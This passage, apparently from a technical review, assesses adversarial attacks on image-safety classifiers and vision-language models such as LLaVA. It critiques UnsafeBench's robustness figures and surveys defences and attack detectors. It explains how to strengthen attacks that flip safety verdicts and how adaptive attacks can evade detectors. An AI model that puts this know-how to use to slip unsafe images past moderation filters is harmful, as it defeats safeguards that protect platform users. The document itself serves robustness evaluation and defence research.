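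Four of the classifiers (Q16, MultiHeaded, SD_Filter and NSFW_Detector) add a small decision stage to CLIP's image encoder. The fifth, NudeNet, detects only nudity, and its developers trained it from scratch on about 160,000 pictures.

For each model, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, attacked them with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, and repeated the draw twice more. Every model therefore starts at 100%. After each attack, this percentage of the images still got the correct verdict:

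| Model | FGSM, real | PGD, real | DeepFool, real | FGSM, AI | PGD, AI | DeepFool, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 49.7 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 31.3 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| MultiHeaded | 70.7 | 0.1 | 32.1 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 15.7 |
| SD_Filter | 60.3 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 35.3 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| NSFW_Detector | 60.3 | 0.1 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.0 | 32.5 |
| NudeNet | 10.5 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| LLaVA | 78.4 | 71.2 | 45.8 | 64.8 | 58.7 | 46.9 |
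| InstructBLIP | 62.1 | 47.2 | 16.3 | 64.8 | 56.5 | 32.4 |

As a control, the researchers added random Gaussian noise within the same budget. On real images, the noise changed at most 0.1% of any ordinary classifier's verdicts, 0.5% of InstructBLIP's and 5.5% of LLaVA's.

The standard deviation over the three draws never exceeded four percentage points. It measures how much the results varied with the images sampled, not how well the attack worked. For NudeNet on AI-generated images it was zero in every column, which would be unlikely if the three samples differed. NudeNet may have classified so few of these images correctly that each draw returned the same ones.

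Each model was tested on images it had classified correctly, so the samples differed between models. A model that classifies nearly everything as safe would have a sample made up almost entirely of safe images, and Qu and colleagues don't report how many safe and unsafe images each sample contained. The labels are also partly a matter of judgement. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, was 0.47 for this dataset. When people disagree about an image, a change in the model's classification is not clearly an error.

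### Are the VLMs harder to fool?

Qu and colleagues conclude that the VLMs are the most robust of the seven models. On real images, they report average robust accuracies of 72.5% for LLaVA and 56.3% for InstructBLIP, against 29.9% to 50.7% for the ordinary classifiers. But the Gaussian noise, which hardly affects any of the models, raises these averages. Without it, every model's average is lower. The VLMs still lead, with 65.1% for LLaVA and 41.9% for InstructBLIP, against 34.3% for the best ordinary classifier, MultiHeaded.

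Averaging over attacks is questionable even without the noise, since an attacker can run all three and use whichever works. Under the strongest single attack, LLaVA keeps 45.8% of its correct verdicts on real images, InstructBLIP keeps 16.3%, and no ordinary classifier keeps more than 0.2%. This looks like an even bigger advantage for the VLMs, provided the attacks were as well suited to them as to the classifiers.

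The PGD results suggest that the attacks did not find every perturbation that would have worked on the VLMs. PGD was the strongest attack in every comparison on the five classifiers, but it was much weaker than DeepFool on both VLMs, although both attacks had the same budget and up to 100 steps. PGD could also have used any perturbation that DeepFool found within the budget. It therefore missed a working perturbation for at least 25% of the real images tested on LLaVA, or about 127 in each sample of 500, and for at least 31% of those tested on InstructBLIP.

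An unsuitable step size for PGD could explain this gap, but robustness can't, because DeepFool's successes prove that the perturbations exist. The paper's appendix gives no step size for PGD and doesn't mention restarts. If each step were 0.0001, a pixel value would have to move in the same direction for all 100 steps to change as much as it does in FGSM's single step. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic could also cancel steps that small.

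The two attacks may also have optimized different objectives. PGD raised the probability of a fixed target text, but the paper doesn't say which function DeepFool used on the VLMs. If that function compared the two verdicts more directly, the gap would come from the objective rather than the search. If the program also used the wrong norm printed in the DeepFool formula, its steps would have been too large, and RoBERTa would have received replies to a more varied series of images. Finally, some DeepFool perturbations might have exceeded the budget, although Qu and colleagues state that all of them stayed within 0.01. Anyone with the saved images could check this.

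The results could also err in the other direction, by overstating how often PGD and DeepFool succeed. A single dose of random noise changed LLaVA's verdict on 5.5% of the images, about a quarter as many as FGSM changed. PGD and DeepFool had up to 100 chances per image and stopped at the first opposite verdict. If an image had a 0.3% chance of a stray change at each step, 26% of full-length runs would succeed by luck. A fair control would show the model up to 100 random patterns for each image under the same stopping rule. Repeating the question on the unaltered images would also help show whether LLaVA's replies vary without any noise.

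### Signs of a weak attack

Researchers who test defences for image classifiers have often found that a defence looked robust because attacks could not get useful gradients from it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of them owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, wrong, random, or too small or large to use. Attacks that worked around the problem defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

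They list five results that should make a tester suspect the attack:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation doesn't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

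Each result would be impossible with a perfect search. Fox and colleagues saw the fifth sign when Llama's accuracy rose at larger budgets.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for testing robustness. They advise testers to double the number of steps and check whether the attack's success rate rises, to try at least ten random starting points, and to report every setting. They advise against relying on FGSM alone. They say DeepFool can be useful but takes more care to apply correctly than a gradient attack with many iterations. They warn that an evaluation can pass every item on the list and still be wrong.

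The UnsafeBench table passes the simplest check, since PGD beats FGSM for all seven models on both kinds of image. DeepFool does not always beat FGSM. On AI-generated images, DeepFool left NudeNet with 8.2% and FGSM left it with 7.6%, so DeepFool must have missed at least a few adversarial images that existed for that model. The paper has no results for different numbers of steps. Its only test without gradients added noise to each image once, whereas Carlini and colleagues suggest trying 10,000 or more random patterns per image.

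Doubling the steps would be especially informative here. When Schlarmann and Hein tried to force OpenFlamingo to write an exact sentence, the success rate rose from 12% after 100 steps to 56% after 500, and kept rising after that. A tester who stopped at 100 would have greatly overestimated the model's resistance. A one-word verdict should need fewer steps than a sentence, but there is no evidence that 100 were enough. Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

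The loss at each step would show more than the final success rate. For an attack aimed at a target text, the loss for that text should mostly fall. Other patterns suggest particular faults:

| Loss for the target text | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| does not move | the gradient never reaches the pixels, or rounding cancels the steps |
| jumps up and down | the steps are too large |
| is still falling at the last step | there are too few steps |
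| levels off at a high value | the search is stuck, or the budget is too small |
| becomes very low, but the verdict stays the same | the target text or the answer reader is at fault |

### One budget is not enough

Qu and colleagues used only one budget. Running the attack at several would show whether robust accuracy falls steadily to the level of guessing as the budget grows, as it should. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey square. The model has to give every grey square the same verdict, so it can do no better than guess. If LLaVA still did much better than guessing at this budget, the attack would be broken.

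Qu and colleagues report that AI-generated images make most of the models easier to attack, and they link this to the classifiers' lower confidence on such images. Under FGSM, Q16 keeps 49.7% on real images and 31.3% on AI-generated ones. PGD, the strongest attack, shows no such difference at this budget because it reduces the ordinary classifiers to almost zero on both. A smaller budget, such as a quarter of a grey level, might leave enough correct verdicts to compare.

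The results for the VLMs are mixed. InstructBLIP was less vulnerable on AI-generated images under all three attacks. LLaVA was more vulnerable on them under FGSM and PGD, and about equally vulnerable under DeepFool.

### The worst case for each image

An attacker needs only one attack to work on a given image. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them:

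$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_a c_a(x_i)$$

Here $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 if the model is still correct about image $i$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. AutoAttack uses the same rule.

The published table gives only totals for each attack, which limit the possible range of LLaVA's robust accuracy against all three combined but don't determine its exact value. On real images, FGSM changed 21.6% of LLaVA's verdicts, PGD 28.8% and DeepFool 54.2%. If DeepFool also changed every verdict that FGSM or PGD changed, robust accuracy is 45.8%. If the three attacks mostly succeeded on different images, it could be zero, because the percentages add up to more than 100. If their successes were independent, it would be about 26%. Qu and colleagues could calculate the exact figure from their existing records.

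### The fine-tuned LLaVA

Qu and colleagues also built PerspectiveVision by fine-tuning LLaVA on 80% of UnsafeBench with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. On 500 correctly classified images from the remaining 20%, 96.0% of its verdicts stayed the same under FGSM, 92.6% under PGD and 93.6% under DeepFool. The average for these three attacks is 94.1%, or 95.2% with the Gaussian noise included. On a separate set of AI-generated pictures, the corresponding averages are 89.4% and 91.2%.

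This is a surprisingly large gain for a model trained without attacked images. Fine-tuning may have moved the model's typical verdict further from the decision boundary, which would be a real improvement. It also trained LLaVA to reply in a fixed format that gives a verdict and, for an unsafe image, a category. If the attack still targeted the bare word "unsafe", it had to change the format as well as the verdict. The samples also differ, because fine-tuning made LLaVA correct on many images it had previously misjudged.

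A transfer test could help separate these explanations. The tester would compute perturbations on the original LLaVA and show the perturbed images to the fine-tuned model. If they fooled it more often than images perturbed using the fine-tuned model, the direct attack must have been failing. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as close as possible to the model under test, so the original LLaVA is an obvious choice here.

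### Stronger attacks on the same model

Several groups have attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version in UnsafeBench, on questions from VQA v2. Their tests include the questions that the model gets wrong without an attack, so the last column below divides the accuracy after the attack by the accuracy before it. Budgets are in grey levels, and UnsafeBench's budget of 0.01 equals 2.55 grey levels.

| Test | Budget | Before | After | Share kept |
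|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, PGD | 2.55 | 100% | 71.2% | 71% |
| Qu and colleagues, DeepFool | 2.55 | 100% | 45.8% | 46% |
| *SmoothShift*, APGD | 2 | 76.4% | 36.3% | 48% |
| *SmoothShift*, APGD | 4 | 76.4% | 30.3% | 40% |
| Malik and colleagues, APGD | 4 | 75.5% | 28.4% | 38% |
| Malik and colleagues, APGD | 8 | 75.5% | 26.3% | 35% |
| Malik and colleagues, combined attack | 8 | 75.5% | 0% | 0% |
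| *Robust CLIP*, combined attack | 2 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 4% |

The APGD results from *SmoothShift* (2026) at two and four grey levels are close to DeepFool's on UnsafeBench. The combined attacks show that LLaVA keeps fewer of its correct answers at such budgets than the 40% to 50% that the APGD results alone might suggest.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran a simple attack and a combined attack on 500 images per dataset. The simple attack used 100 steps of APGD in 16-bit arithmetic to lower the probability of a single correct answer. The combined attack targeted several correct answers, set aside the questions the model now got wrong, and attacked the rest again in 32-bit arithmetic. With perturbations limited to eight grey levels, accuracy on VQA v2 was 26.3% under the simple attack and zero under the combined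 attack, so all of the remaining 26.3% was due to the simple attack failing to find perturbations that worked.

Their simple attack also produced one of the warning signs, a rise in accuracy when the attack was allowed larger changes. On TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs, accuracy was 6.2% when pixel values could change by up to four grey levels and 6.5% when they could change by up to eight. The combined attack reduced accuracy to zero, which confirmed that the small rise came from a weak search.

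*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) uses a similar series of attacks, ending with 100 steps of APGD at 32-bit precision, and describes LLaVA with its original encoder as "completely vulnerable". Numerical precision seems to account for part of the difference between simple and combined attacks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP classifiers were significantly stronger at 32-bit precision than at 16-bit. It also criticises PGD tests that rely on one fixed step size and one loss.

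Any wrong answer counted as a success in these tests, so the attacker's goal was easier than in UnsafeBench. The zero for VQA v2 therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could reverse every safety verdict.

Schlarmann and Hein ran 500-step targeted attacks on OpenFlamingo to make it write a given sentence. With a four-word sentence, the attack succeeded for 51.7% of photographs when each pixel could change by at most one grey level, and for 100% when the limit was four. With an eight-word sentence, the rates were 4.0% and 83.8%. When the prompt contained four example pictures that the attack could also alter, the rate for the four-word sentence at one grey level rose to 86.0%. Malik and colleagues ran 10,000-step targeted attacks on LLaVA, with three target captions for each of 25 photographs. Their success rates approached 100% at limits of both four and eight grey levels.

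The yes-or-no test by Wang and colleagues, in which LLaVA and other models almost always denied that a visible object was present, is closer still to a two-way verdict. Its budget of four grey levels is about one and a half times UnsafeBench's, and an answer about a visible object may be easier to reverse than a judgement about safety. Even so, PGD's 71.2% is unlikely to reflect LLaVA's true robustness. DeepFool's 45.8% is an upper limit on that robustness, provided that its perturbations stayed within the budget and RoBERTa classified the replies correctly. The true figure is probably much lower, but nobody has published a combined attack on the UnsafeBench images.

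Four of the ordinary classifiers process images with CLIP, as LLaVA does, and PGD changed at least 99.8% of their correct verdicts. Small perturbations can therefore shift CLIP's output far enough to reverse a safety decision. LLaVA's language model might use that output in a way that is harder to exploit, or the attack's search might have stopped too early. The UnsafeBench results are consistent with both explanations. They support the narrower claim that the two VLMs were harder to fool than the ordinary classifiers with these particular attacks and settings.

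### How the answer reader changes the score

An attack on a VLM can work perfectly and still get a misleading score if the answer reader misjudges the replies. Suppose a model first answers "Safe", the attack aims at "unsafe", and five altered images produce the replies below. Four scoring rules count different replies as successes:

| Reply after the attack | Differs from "Safe" | Contains "unsafe" | Unsafe or a refusal | Means unsafe |
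|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "This picture is not safe" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "I would not call it unsafe" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "I can't assess this image" | yes | no | yes | no |
| "Window window window" | yes | no | no | no |

The success rate is 100% under the first rule, 40% under the second, 60% under the third and 40% under the fourth. Only one reply counts as a success under both the second and fourth rules.

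Schlarmann and Hein counted a targeted attack as successful only if the reply contained the whole target sentence. This rule is easy to reproduce and suits attacks that need exact words, such as a web address. It misses paraphrases, so it underestimates how often the attack makes the model convey the intended meaning. In an untargeted test, matching words overestimates the attack's success, because a correct answer in new words counts as a failure.

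They also used BLEU-4, which gives partial credit for shared sequences of words. For the eight-word sentence at one grey level, BLEU-4 was 10.0 out of 100 while the exact success rate was 4.0%, so some replies contained only parts of the target. Partial credit is a poor guide when the reply and the target give opposite verdicts, since "The image is safe" and "The image is unsafe" share three of four words.

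Human reference answers can also make an attack look weaker than it is. On VizWiz, a set of visual questions with ten human answers each, OpenFlamingo's accuracy fell from 17.94% to 3.05% with perturbations of one grey level and to 2.06% with four. Schlarmann and Hein noticed that one of the ten answers was often "unanswerable", even where others answered the question. They usually attacked one of the informative answers, so a model that replied "unanswerable" could still earn credit. This may be one reason accuracy fell by a smaller proportion on VizWiz than on OK-VQA.

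*PDA* (2026) follows common practice by scoring the model's answers on how well they match human answers, and its captions with CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure the similarity between a caption and its image. Similarity scores can show that captions got worse on average, but converting them into a success rate requires choosing a threshold.

UnsafeBench uses a trained RoBERTa classifier that can recognise a verdict in many wordings. But Qu and colleagues counted refusals as "unsafe", which makes the attack look more successful only on safe images, since "unsafe" is the correct verdict on an unsafe image. For a website that filters images, the dangerous mistake is to pass an unsafe image as safe. Carlini and colleagues give a similar example from malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. The UnsafeBench table combines both kinds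 of error, so it doesn't show how often the attack would get an unsafe image through a filter.

Uncertain replies could distort the score further. Qu and colleagues randomly labeled the few they got on unaltered images "safe" or "unsafe", but attacked images may produce many more. If the program also assigned a random label after every step of an attack, five uncertain replies in a row would give a 97% chance of at least one false success. The stopping rule described in the paper would avoid this error, but someone would have to check the code to confirm that the program follows it.

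In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues use a language model as a judge. They give it the original caption, the target caption and the victim model's new caption, and ask it to score the new one. A new caption similar to the original scores 0, one unrelated to both scores 0.5, and one that roughly matches the target scores 1. In one example, the original caption describes a bird in a birch tree and the target describes men playing beach volleyball. The victim's caption about men playing volleyball on sand scores 1, although its wording differs from the target's. In another example, the target describes a horse-drawn trolley full of people, and a caption about a small bus scores 0.5.

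The middle score separates drift from a successful targeted attack, but averaging the scores loses this distinction. An average of 0.5 could mean that every reply drifted, or that half hit the target and the rest did not change. A tester should report how many replies received each score.

The judge also has to explain its score, so a person can check its reasoning. Its instructions are weak because, as printed, a score of 1 requires the generated text to resemble "the actual generated text", which compares the reply with itself. In the published examples the judge compared the reply with the target anyway, but another model might not.

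For a two-way verdict, the judge would need other categories: same verdict, opposite verdict, no verdict, refusal and broken text. Whatever method a tester uses to classify the replies, people should check a sample of its decisions on replies to attacked images, and check the apparent successes separately.

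## Defences measured with these attacks

Adversarial training, which *Robust CLIP* describes as the most prominent defence against adversarial examples, runs an attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images, the engineer attacks the current network with its weights held fixed, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put both steps into one formula:

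$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack with a fixed budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. The attack has to run again on every pass, because images that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one.

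### From FGSM training to PGD training

The earliest practical version of adversarial training used FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of the losses for each original digit and its FGSM version. With a budget of 0.25, the error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error on unaltered digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and then to an average of 0.78% after they enlarged the network and changed the stopping rule. When the network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

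The attacker in this test could compute the trained network's gradients, but took only the single step that the network had trained against. This step missed some adversarial examples. The trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on the original network, a higher rate than for images computed on the trained network itself. A perfect attack with full access would do at least as well as a transferred one, so the network's true error within the budget was at least 19.6%. A multi-step attack might have produced a much higher error rate.

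Training against FGSM can fail because the attack checks only one point per image. In the earlier overshooting example, the loss peaked halfway along the FGSM step and returned to its starting value by the end. A network with this loss would gain almost nothing from more FGSM training, yet PGD would find the peak. Training can produce such a network because lowering the loss only at the end of the FGSM step reduces the training loss as much as flattening it everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that the sign function's derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update cannot account for how the perturbation will change when the weights do.

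PGD training prevents much of this by searching many points inside the perturbation budget. When Croce and Hein attacked the MIT team's PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was only three percentage points lower than reported, but still just 44%. Progress since then has been slow for ordinary networks. In 2026 tests, the new attack in *SDM* still fooled two adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks on more than half the images. These networks are mid-sized and were trained with common methods, so the results don't show how robust the best classifiers are.

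### Retraining only the image encoder

Adversarially training a whole VLM takes a lot of compute because every attack step needs a gradient through the language model. But LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use CLIP's image encoder unchanged, so a developer can make the encoder robust separately and then swap it in.

Mao and colleagues trained a robust CLIP encoder in 2023 with TeCoA, which applies the cross-entropy loss to text descriptions of ImageNet's classes. *Robust CLIP* identifies two drawbacks of this method. Training on one fixed list of descriptions can distort the encoder's output for everything outside the list. The loss also depends only on the direction of the encoder's output vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily, and the language model in a VLM is sensitive to that length.

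The alternative in *Robust CLIP*, called FARE, uses no text or labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert E_\theta(x_i+\delta_i) - E_0(x_i)\rVert_2^2$$

Here $E_0$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder and $E_\theta$ is the encoder being trained. The inner attack increases the distance between the encoder's output and the original output, and the weight update reduces it. The budget includes a perturbation of zero, so a low loss also keeps the output for unaltered images close to the original. The language model can then use the new encoder's output without retraining.

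Small changes in an image's output vector provably cause only small changes in its similarity to any text. If two image vectors both have length 10 and lie 0.1 apart, their cosine similarities to the same description differ by at most 0.02. A lead of 0.05 for "dog" over "cat" would therefore survive, since each similarity could shift by at most 0.02, narrowing the gap by at most 0.04.

FARE training took ten PGD steps per image and two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP. The team trained one encoder with a budget of 2/255 and another with 4/255. With the second encoder, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 30.5% of VQA v2 questions correctly under the combined untargeted attack at 4/255, compared with 0.0% with the original encoder. The model's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74.5% to 68.3%.

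The defence's effect on performance on clean images varied widely between tasks. As a classifier, the same encoder dropped from 62.6% to 18.3% accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but improved slightly on CalTech's photographs of general objects. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in a picture, LLaVA's F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3.

An attacker who knows that a defence has replaced the encoder can compute gradients through the new weights, as the main tests in *Robust CLIP* did. A separate transfer test shows that attacks computed on the original model would have overstated the defence's robustness. LLaVA with the 4/255 FARE encoder had a caption score of 105.3 on images perturbed to attack LLaVA with its original encoder, about the same as on unaltered images. Attacking the defended model directly cut the score to 40.9.

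*Robust CLIP* also includes targeted attacks, run for 10,000 APGD steps on 25 images for each of six target texts. They forced the exact text from the original LLaVA every time, at both 2/255 and 4/255, but never succeeded against the encoder trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is strong evidence that this attack rarely works, though a true success rate of 1% or 2% could easily produce the same result. Producing an exact sentence is also much harder than reversing a verdict. An attack aimed at a one-word opposite answer, which the study did not try, might succeed far more often, since the untargeted attack removed more than half of the same model's correct answers.

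### AdPO: training on preferred answers

In *AdPO*, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025) brought the language model back into training but still updated only the image encoder. To save computation, they trained CLIP's encoder with a language model of 450 million parameters, then moved the encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

The method adapts direct preference optimisation, a technique for training language models on pairs of replies in which one is better. For each photograph, AdPO attacks the encoder and asks the model to describe both versions. The description of the clean image, $r_w$, is the preferred reply, and the description of the attacked image, $r_l$, is the rejected one. If $P_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model and $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, the preference loss is

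$$L_P = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{P(r_w \mid x, q)}{P_0(r_w \mid x, q)} - \beta \log\frac{P(r_l \mid x+\delta, q)}{P_0(r_l \mid x+\delta, q)}\right)$$

where $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls when the clean description becomes more probable for the clean image, or when the wrong description becomes less probable for the attacked one.

Like an untargeted attack on text, this loss lacks a target. It makes the wrong description of the attacked image less likely without specifying what the model should write instead. Liu and colleagues found that it did little for robustness, which they attribute to preference training's potential to teach a model which wording to favour while it neglects the image. They therefore added a second loss, $L_A$, the cross-entropy for the clean description given the attacked image, which supplies the missing target. The total is $L_P + \lambda L_A$, with $\lambda$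 set to 1. They contradict themselves on the effect of a larger $\lambda$, saying in one place that it improves robustness and in another that it improves clean accuracy. The first is more plausible, since $\lambda$ multiplies the only term that trains the model to describe attacked images correctly.

The attack inside AdPO's training is untargeted, with ten PGD steps that move the encoder's output away from the original. Liu and colleagues give three reasons for this choice:

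- It needs no labels and no text encoder, so it can use any collection of images.
- It succeeds often, which gives the training a steady supply of wrong descriptions.
- It is broader than an attack on one target, so they expect the model to resist more kinds of attack.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because an attack that moves the encoder's output towards that of another random photograph needs no labels either. The second is consistent with the encoder attacks by Zini and colleagues, in which untargeted attacks succeeded at least 93% of the time and targeted ones less than half the time. Only testing can show whether the third is true.

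For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the paper reports these scores, where the superscript gives the training budget in grey levels:

| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO, 4/255 | VQA v2, clean | VQA v2, 2/255 | VQA v2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| FARE² | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
| AdPO² | 114.3 | 40.7 | 71.9% | 34.1% | 23.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |
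| AdPO⁴ | 109.2 | 47.8 | 70.0% | 41.1% | 32.4% |

AdPO's advantage is clear for captions, which resemble the descriptions it trains on, and small for questions. It still reduces performance on clean images, though less than FARE does. On TextVQA, which requires reading words in photographs, AdPO⁴ lowered LLaVA's clean accuracy from 37.1% to 30.0%. Under attack at 4/255, it scored 10.1%, slightly below FARE⁴'s 10.9%.

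Liu and colleagues conclude that the larger training budget improves robustness but somewhat reduces clean accuracy. Their OpenFlamingo results don't fit this, because AdPO² beat AdPO⁴ on every dataset, on unaltered images and at both attack budgets. A simple trade-off can't explain that result, and the cause may be how the encoder transfers from the small model.

The untargeted test used 100 APGD steps with correct captions as labels, and set aside images whose scores had already fallen below a threshold. The scores for the original CLIP and FARE match those in *Robust CLIP* exactly, although each study describes a random sample of 500 images. Liu and colleagues may have used the same sample and attack code, or copied the earlier scores. If they copied the scores, the comparison is fair only if AdPO faced an equally strong attack, including the final steps in 32-bit arithmetic.

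The targeted test used 10,000 APGD steps at 4/255, with five target texts and 20 images for each. The attack never succeeded against either AdPO encoder and succeeded three times in 100 against FARE², a difference small enough to be chance. As in *Robust CLIP*, the targets were whole texts rather than opposite answers.

### Detecting attacked images by redrawing them

A detector leaves the VLM as it is and tries to flag attacked images. An attacker who knows about the detector then has two aims, to get the chosen reply and to avoid being flagged. The attack can include both in its loss:

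$$L(\theta, x+\delta, r_o) + \lambda D(x+\delta)$$

where $D$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ now sets how much the attacker cares about staying hidden. Attacks adapted to a defence in this way are the most informative test of it. A detector that catches ordinary PGD images may only have learned to recognise images whose maker was not trying to hide.

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector that uses the VLM's caption to check the input image. A text-to-image model generates a new image from the caption, and an image encoder compares it with the original. If an attack makes the VLM describe a dog as a pizza, the new image shows a pizza, and its similarity to the original should be low. The detector flags any input whose similarity score is below a threshold. A randomised version picks the text-to-image model and the encoders at random each time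 and adds slight noise to the encoders' weights, so that an attacker cannot prepare for one fixed combination.

This defence works only when the reply describes the picture. If an attack reverses the VLM's verdict, the reply may be just "No" or "The image is safe", which gives a text-to-image model too little detail to generate a useful image for comparison. The operator could ask the VLM for a separate caption, but a perturbation computed for one question may leave the caption correct, and the comparison would then miss the attack.

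Fares and colleagues tested the randomised version on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images per setting, so guessing would score 50%. Detection accuracy reached 99% on BLIP-2, but only 85% on LLaVA, 81% on OpenFlamingo and 67% on MiniGPT-4. Three rival detectors reached 85% on MiniGPT-4. Some of the VLM attacks were targeted, meaning they tried to make the model produce a caption from another picture. The team ran FGSM, PGD and DeepFool only on two ordinary classifiers, DenseNet and MobileNet, where detection accuracy was mostly between 74% and 86%.

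These accuracies do not show the false-alarm rate. In a test of the basic version on BLIP-2, an ensemble of encoders caught 89.1% of targeted attacks and wrongly flagged 11.1% of clean images. On Img2Prompt, another VLM, the rates were 83.4% and 16.7%. The full process also took about 15 seconds per image. Using fewer drawing steps could cut that to 1.2 seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

Fares and colleagues tested attackers who knew the defence. Such an attacker's main obstacle is the caption, because its discrete words block the gradient between the VLM and the drawing model. The researchers trained a small network to bridge this gap and averaged the gradient over the detector's random choices. With a budget of 8 grey levels and 100 PGD steps, detection accuracy still exceeded 98% when the detector used seven or more encoders. But the test used only ten image-target pairs, and earlier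 targeted attacks on VLMs often needed far more than 100 steps.

Their supplementary test, which used a different attack loss, gave much lower figures. When the attacker knew every encoder in use, the basic version's accuracy was 55% with one encoder and 75% with five. Adding noise to the weights changed these to 50% and 85%. The results are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a sample of 20 images, so each 5-point difference may be a single image. This is too little evidence to support Fares and colleagues' description of the detector as highly robust to adaptive attacks, and with a single known encoder it did no better than chance.

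### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a detector that does not use captions. It uses a CLIP-type model to compare an image with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which a small neural network uses to classify the image as clean or attacked.

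Some of the numbers measure how strongly the image matches each category, or whether related prompts get similar scores. Others measure how far the pattern differs from the pattern for clean images, and how much it changes when the software slightly shifts, blurs or recolours the picture. These stability measures helped most. In one test, adding them to the category measures raised the share of attacked images caught from 74.10% to 88.25%, at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate.

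Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked CLIP-type classifiers that choose among class descriptions, so the results don't cover VLMs that write free text. They used PGD, momentum-based iterative FGSM, a Carlini–Wagner attack, AutoAttack, and Flow, which bends the image slightly instead of changing pixel brightness directly. For PGD and AutoAttack, the L-infinity budget was 0.04 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 0.03 on STL-10, or about ten and eight grey levels if they used the 0-to-1 scale. PGD ran for 20 steps at the larger budget and 10 at the smaller. They report no test in which the attacker had to produce a label chosen in advance.

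The detector is scored by AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%. When the detector was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, AUC ranged from 91.0% to 99.95%. When it was trained only on PGD images and tested on the other attacks, AUC was between 90.1% and 99.8%, which is good evidence that it had learned more than features specific to PGD.

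A much simpler detector that uses only the classifier's confidence sometimes did better than the full response-profile detector. On Tiny-ImageNet it scored higher in 6 of the 15 comparisons, including 99.5% to the full detector's 91.7% on the Carlini–Wagner attack against one model. It was far less reliable on STL-10, where its AUC fell as low as 58.3%. It took about 6 milliseconds per image, compared with about 30 for the full detector.

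AUC is a poor guide to how a detector would perform in use, where attacked images may be rare. The paper gives a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate only for PGD on CIFAR-10 with one model, where the full detector caught 92.85% of attacked images and flagged 5% of clean ones. If a website received 100,000 images and 100 of them were attacked, a detector with those rates would catch about 93 attacked images and also flag 4,995 clean ones. Only about one flagged image in 55 would be a real attack. With MirrorCheck's rates on BLIP-2, it would be about one in 126.

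The scores drop considerably when the attack takes the detector into account. On CIFAR-10, AUC was 82.4% for PGD, 78.6% for the Carlini–Wagner attack and 76.9% for Flow, whereas ordinary versions of these attacks gave about 99% or more on a similar model. On STL-10 it ranged from 81.4% to 86.0%. Four older detectors, which measure where an image's vector lies relative to those of other images, did worse under the same protocol, at 61.7% to 78.4%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give the adapted attack's loss or say how they balanced fooling the classifier against evading the detector, and they report no false-alarm rate for this test. A longer or better-tuned attack could lower the scores further.
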